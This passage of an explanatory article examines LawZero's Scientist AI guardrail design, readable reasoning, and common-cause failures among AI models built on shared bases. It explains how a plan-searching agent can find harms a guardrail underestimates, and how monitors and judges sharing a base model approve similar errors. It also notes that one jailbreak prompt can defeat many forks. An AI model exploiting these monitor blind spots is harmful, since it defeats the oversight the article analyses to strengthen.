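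The proof is short, and the difficult question is whether C and R are small. Bengio's team argues that R is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because the training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors.

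The figure for the chatbot is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the theorem's intuition does depend on errors being mostly unrelated, and in practice one misunderstanding can cause thousands of errors. A predictor that does not realise how flattery can deepen a delusion may misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the probability would then be closer to 1%. Ariane 5's two guidance units both failed because they ran the same software. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, warning that dangerous networks could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that training hardly constrains.

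Nobody can yet calculate C or R. The researchers propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems built around the predictor.

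### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it has since obtained C$300 million from the two governments. LawZero is also opening an office in Berlin. LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating core components at scale.

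Its published results are still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that labels claims and facts must do but does not provide a finished one. The predictor depends heavily on that program, which would have to process an enormous amount of text and could introduce errors. If it labelled a widespread rumour as a measurement, the predictor would treat it as established.

The experiments on LawZero's research page use other developers' models. In one, the team disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights while they processed a passage, then asked them which sentence had been affected. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment is useful for understanding current AI, but it does not test whether a Scientist AI would be accurate or free of goals.

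Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article that supports the project, gives 2027 as the expected date for the first working products. The system would first monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and block actions that seem too risky. This is a sensible place to start, since a company could add such a guardrail without giving up the agent it already uses. The guardrail could also be compared directly with existing safety filters on the same actions.

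### Could it compete with agents?

Companies want AI that does things, such as writing software or booking travel, and a system that only answers questions may lose to one that acts. Bengio replies that the whole product can act even if the predictor does not. Ordinary software would run the searches and call the tools, the predictor would estimate the results, and the guardrail would check each step. He told the interviewer Wiblin in April 2026 that he had extended the design to make a capable agent without losing the design's safety guarantees. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, wrote in its introduction to the interview that agents built this way might even be more capable because they would reason better.

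The published safety argument does not yet support this reply, since it excludes agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a subject of current research and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, an accurate predictor can still be slower or more expensive than its competitors.

Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because leading models improve so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero's government funding is large for a non-profit but might not cover developing even one leading system. Tupolev's own bomber lost out to a copy of the B-29 partly because it might also have come too late. LawZero can avoid some of this pressure if its guardrail doesn't need to match every skill of the agents it checks. But a guardrail that understands much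 less than the agent may miss the most sophisticated dangers.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could supply the goals that the predictor lacks. Software that rates chess moves only makes predictions, but it becomes a player as soon as someone adds a line of code that plays the highest-rated move. In the same way, a user who wants an outcome G can ask about many possible plans and carry out

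the plan a with the highest P(G | a).

The predictor's weights need not change. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

Bengio's answer to both objections is again the guardrail, which should withhold an answer or block an action that makes serious harm more likely. He also prefers goals that people write into visible code to goals that emerge unseen in a network. Visible code has the advantage that an auditor can read it, but this does not help if the user's goal is malicious, or if someone obtains the weights and runs them without the guardrail.

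The guardrail is also more likely to fail when an agent searches for the best plan. If the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one plan in 10,000, a user who asks about a single plan will almost never encounter that error, but an agent that compares 100,000 plans will encounter about ten. The agent may well prefer those plans if dangerous shortcuts are effective and look safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their definition of harm need not be perfect, because nothing in the training pushes the predictor to exploit gaps in the definition. An agent that searches through plans could create that push after training, and any safety case for LawZero's agents will have to address this.

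### Keeping the reasoning readable

A redesign can also remove a useful feature of many current models, which write out part of their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. A user can see that a model misread a date or confused two units, and a developer can see that it reached the right answer by a bad method. Because the reasoning was readable, Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer 2 had begun to reason at length in code comments.

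Words are an inefficient way for a network to store its intermediate results. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while Kimi K2 represents each token internally as 7,168 numbers, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that capacity is probably redundant. A model that passed these numbers from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into words might still think faster or keep more detail, but people could no longer read the steps.

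Written reasoning is an imperfect record, since a model can leave out or misstate what led to its answer, but it is still useful. A developer could give it up without noticing what was lost, because the gain in speed would show up in the first test, while the missing record would matter only when someone needed to find out why the model had gone wrong. AECL made a comparable mistake when it left out the Therac-20's protective circuits, which seemed to duplicate what the software did.

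Bengio's design keeps this feature and tries to make it more reliable. For a hard question, a component called the Explainer generates relevant statements in plain language, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses these estimates to reach its answer. The training penalises probabilities that contradict one another, so it should also penalise a plausible explanation that does not support the answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still contain beliefs that it cannot express in words.

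A developer considering a faster model that does not reason in words could first measure how much harder its mistakes would be to trace. It could train two models on the same data, one that reasons in words and one that does not, and plant the same mistakes in both. Reviewers would then try to find the causes, using the first model's written steps and whatever tools exist for examining the second model's internal numbers.

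## What happens when many developers copy the same design

Copying a design can be sensible for one developer but risky for everyone else. If a popular base model is better than anything a company could train itself, the company should probably use it, and so should many others in the same position. But a flaw in that model can make all their products fail at once.

Copying can do this harm without increasing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each rely on their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, ten models fail each year, whether or not they are related. If they are unrelated, 30 or more failures in one year would be extraordinarily unlikely. If they are all forks of one base model, and a tenth of each model's risk comes from a flaw in that base, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all of them fail together.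 When ten models fail, the affected customers can switch to the other 990 companies, but when all 1,000 fail, no working alternative is left.

### The beta-factor model

A backup is useful only if it does not fail together with the system it backs up. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the study of such common-cause failures. Engineers usually describe the risk with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a system's failures that have the same cause as failures in the other systems. The beta-factor method is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026).

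If each of two systems fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both systems fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the sum is about 0.00108. Two independent systems would both fail with a probability of 0.0001, so the common cause makes a double failure nearly eleven times as likely.

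Adding a third system barely helps. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.001, because the shared cause disables all of them. Halving β to 0.05 reduces the chance that two systems both fail to about 0.0006, which is lower than any number of extra copies could achieve alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three AI agents that vote, and adds that such a system can never be more reliable than the rule that combines the votes.

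The formula assumes that a shared cause disables every system, which is too simple for forks, since fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some of them. In more elaborate models, each system has its own chance of surviving. Estimating β is harder. IEC 61508 gives values of about 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics with deliberately different designs, while *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports values of up to 0.46 for AI reviewers from seven vendors.

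### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*N-version programming* relies on the assumption that β is close to zero when developers work separately. Several teams write the same program independently, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote overrules any version that makes a mistake. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

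Their 27 programmers were students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the task with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

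The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. The excess was even larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one was expected.

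About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Other programmers tested whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle they formed, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees.

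Programmers at both universities introduced these faults independently. Knight and Leveson thought one likely reason was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. So a developer who starts from scratch to avoid a rival's flaws may still reproduce some of them.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that classroom programmers had worked without a rigorous development process, that the acceptance tests were too small, and that the task left little room for variety. In one of their own experiments, programs by six teams contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

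Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also rejected the comparison of faults, because two faults that look unrelated can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong when failures coincide, whatever their cause. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification left less room for variety because it prescribed exact algorithms, while theirs let the programmers choose their own.

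Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to test this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

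Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting was useless, and a recent repetition of their experiment supports that caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding systems. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test came from five systems and were in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points even when a smaller circle could enclose them.

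Even so, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks, using code that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. No combination was more reliable than the best single model.

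### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models share errors on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 open models, pairs that were both wrong did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

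The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature adds to this agreement when the others stay the same.

| Added agreement on wrong answers, in percentage points | 349 open models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | Not measured |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | 5.0 | 13.5 |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above average. The figure for architecture probably includes some inherited defects, because a fork normally has its parent's weights as well as its architecture. Even so, most of the agreement remains when models differ in both developer and architecture.

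Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models, matching each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

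They also tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The developer of the Falcon models had made one version with a transformer and another with Mamba, a different architecture. The table shows how similar the two versions were to each other and to two transformers from other companies, before and after training to follow instructions.

| Pair of models | κ before | κ after |
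|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the Falcon transformer about four times as similar to Llama, and they suspect that developers use similar sets of instructions. But architecture also seems to matter, because the Mamba version of Falcon was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the transformer version was. Neither conclusion is secure, because the comparison included only one Mamba family.

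Shared data is the hardest cause to isolate, because companies train on much of the same public text and rarely publish a full list of their training data. Distillation may add to the effect if models from different companies learned from the same teacher model.

The strongest models may make similar errors regardless of who developed them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause. Mistakes in the test's answer key could account for some of the correlation, because good models that agreed on the correct answer would all be marked wrong.

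*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. These correlations need even more careful interpretation, because even forecasters who work independently tend to err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two forecasters who always answered 50%, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw except a lack of information.

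### Who bears the cost of shared errors

Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

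Measuring correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

The same problem affects companies that use one AI model to supervise another. Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges and found that, after controlling for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A safety monitor built on the same base model as the agent it checks may therefore approve the errors it should catch.

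Similar designs can also harm people outside the industry. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job. But when models rank applicants similarly, a good applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find an employer whose model ranks them higher.

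Companies that want an independent second opinion could choose a model by its behaviour rather than its maker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately, which indicates how many patterns the answers share. Across 38 models, the most different pairs had 48% fewer shared errors above the level expected by chance than the most similar pairs. The link was modest, and even the most different pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce.

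### Finding a flaw and sharing the repair

A common design also has a benefit for everyone, because more people can find a flaw and one repair can serve them all. If each user has a chance d of finding and reporting a flaw in a given month, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a given flaw in any month. A design with 100 users then has a 1% chance of getting a report within a month, while one with 10,000 users has a 63% chance. If the 10,000 users were divided among 100 designs, each group would have to find and repair its own design's flaws.

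This works only for flaws that users can notice. Debian had many users, but each weak key looked normal on its own. Users of the same design may even reassure each other, since they all get the same wrong answer. Comparing different designs can expose such an error, unless the designs share it.

The repair then has to reach everyone affected, and many server operators were slow to replace their weak Debian keys. Forks of AI models are harder to update. The maker of a modified program can often copy a corrected line of code, but a new version of a base model may change billions of weights, so the maker of a fork has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests. Han and Takahashi's adjustment made many forks of one base safer without retraining. It would be easier to distribute, but somebody would still have to apply it to each fork.

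Many makers of forks may never apply a fix. Most of the related text classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues examined had kept their parent's risky file format, but that was one small family, too little to estimate a general rate, and the study's finding concerns a file format rather than how a model behaves. The developer of a base model may not know whom to warn, because fork makers don't have to name the model they started from. Fixing a model is much easier for a company that runs it itself. When Perplexity corrected the compressed model that had begun refusing again, its customers did not have to install anything.

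A shared repair also helps only if there is time between the first failure and later ones. The Therac-25 overdoses happened over 19 months, long enough for a warning from one clinic to protect patients at another. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a popular base model can try it on thousands of forks the same day. Publishing a repair can increase the danger for a while, because it shows attackers what to look for in forks that nobody has updated.
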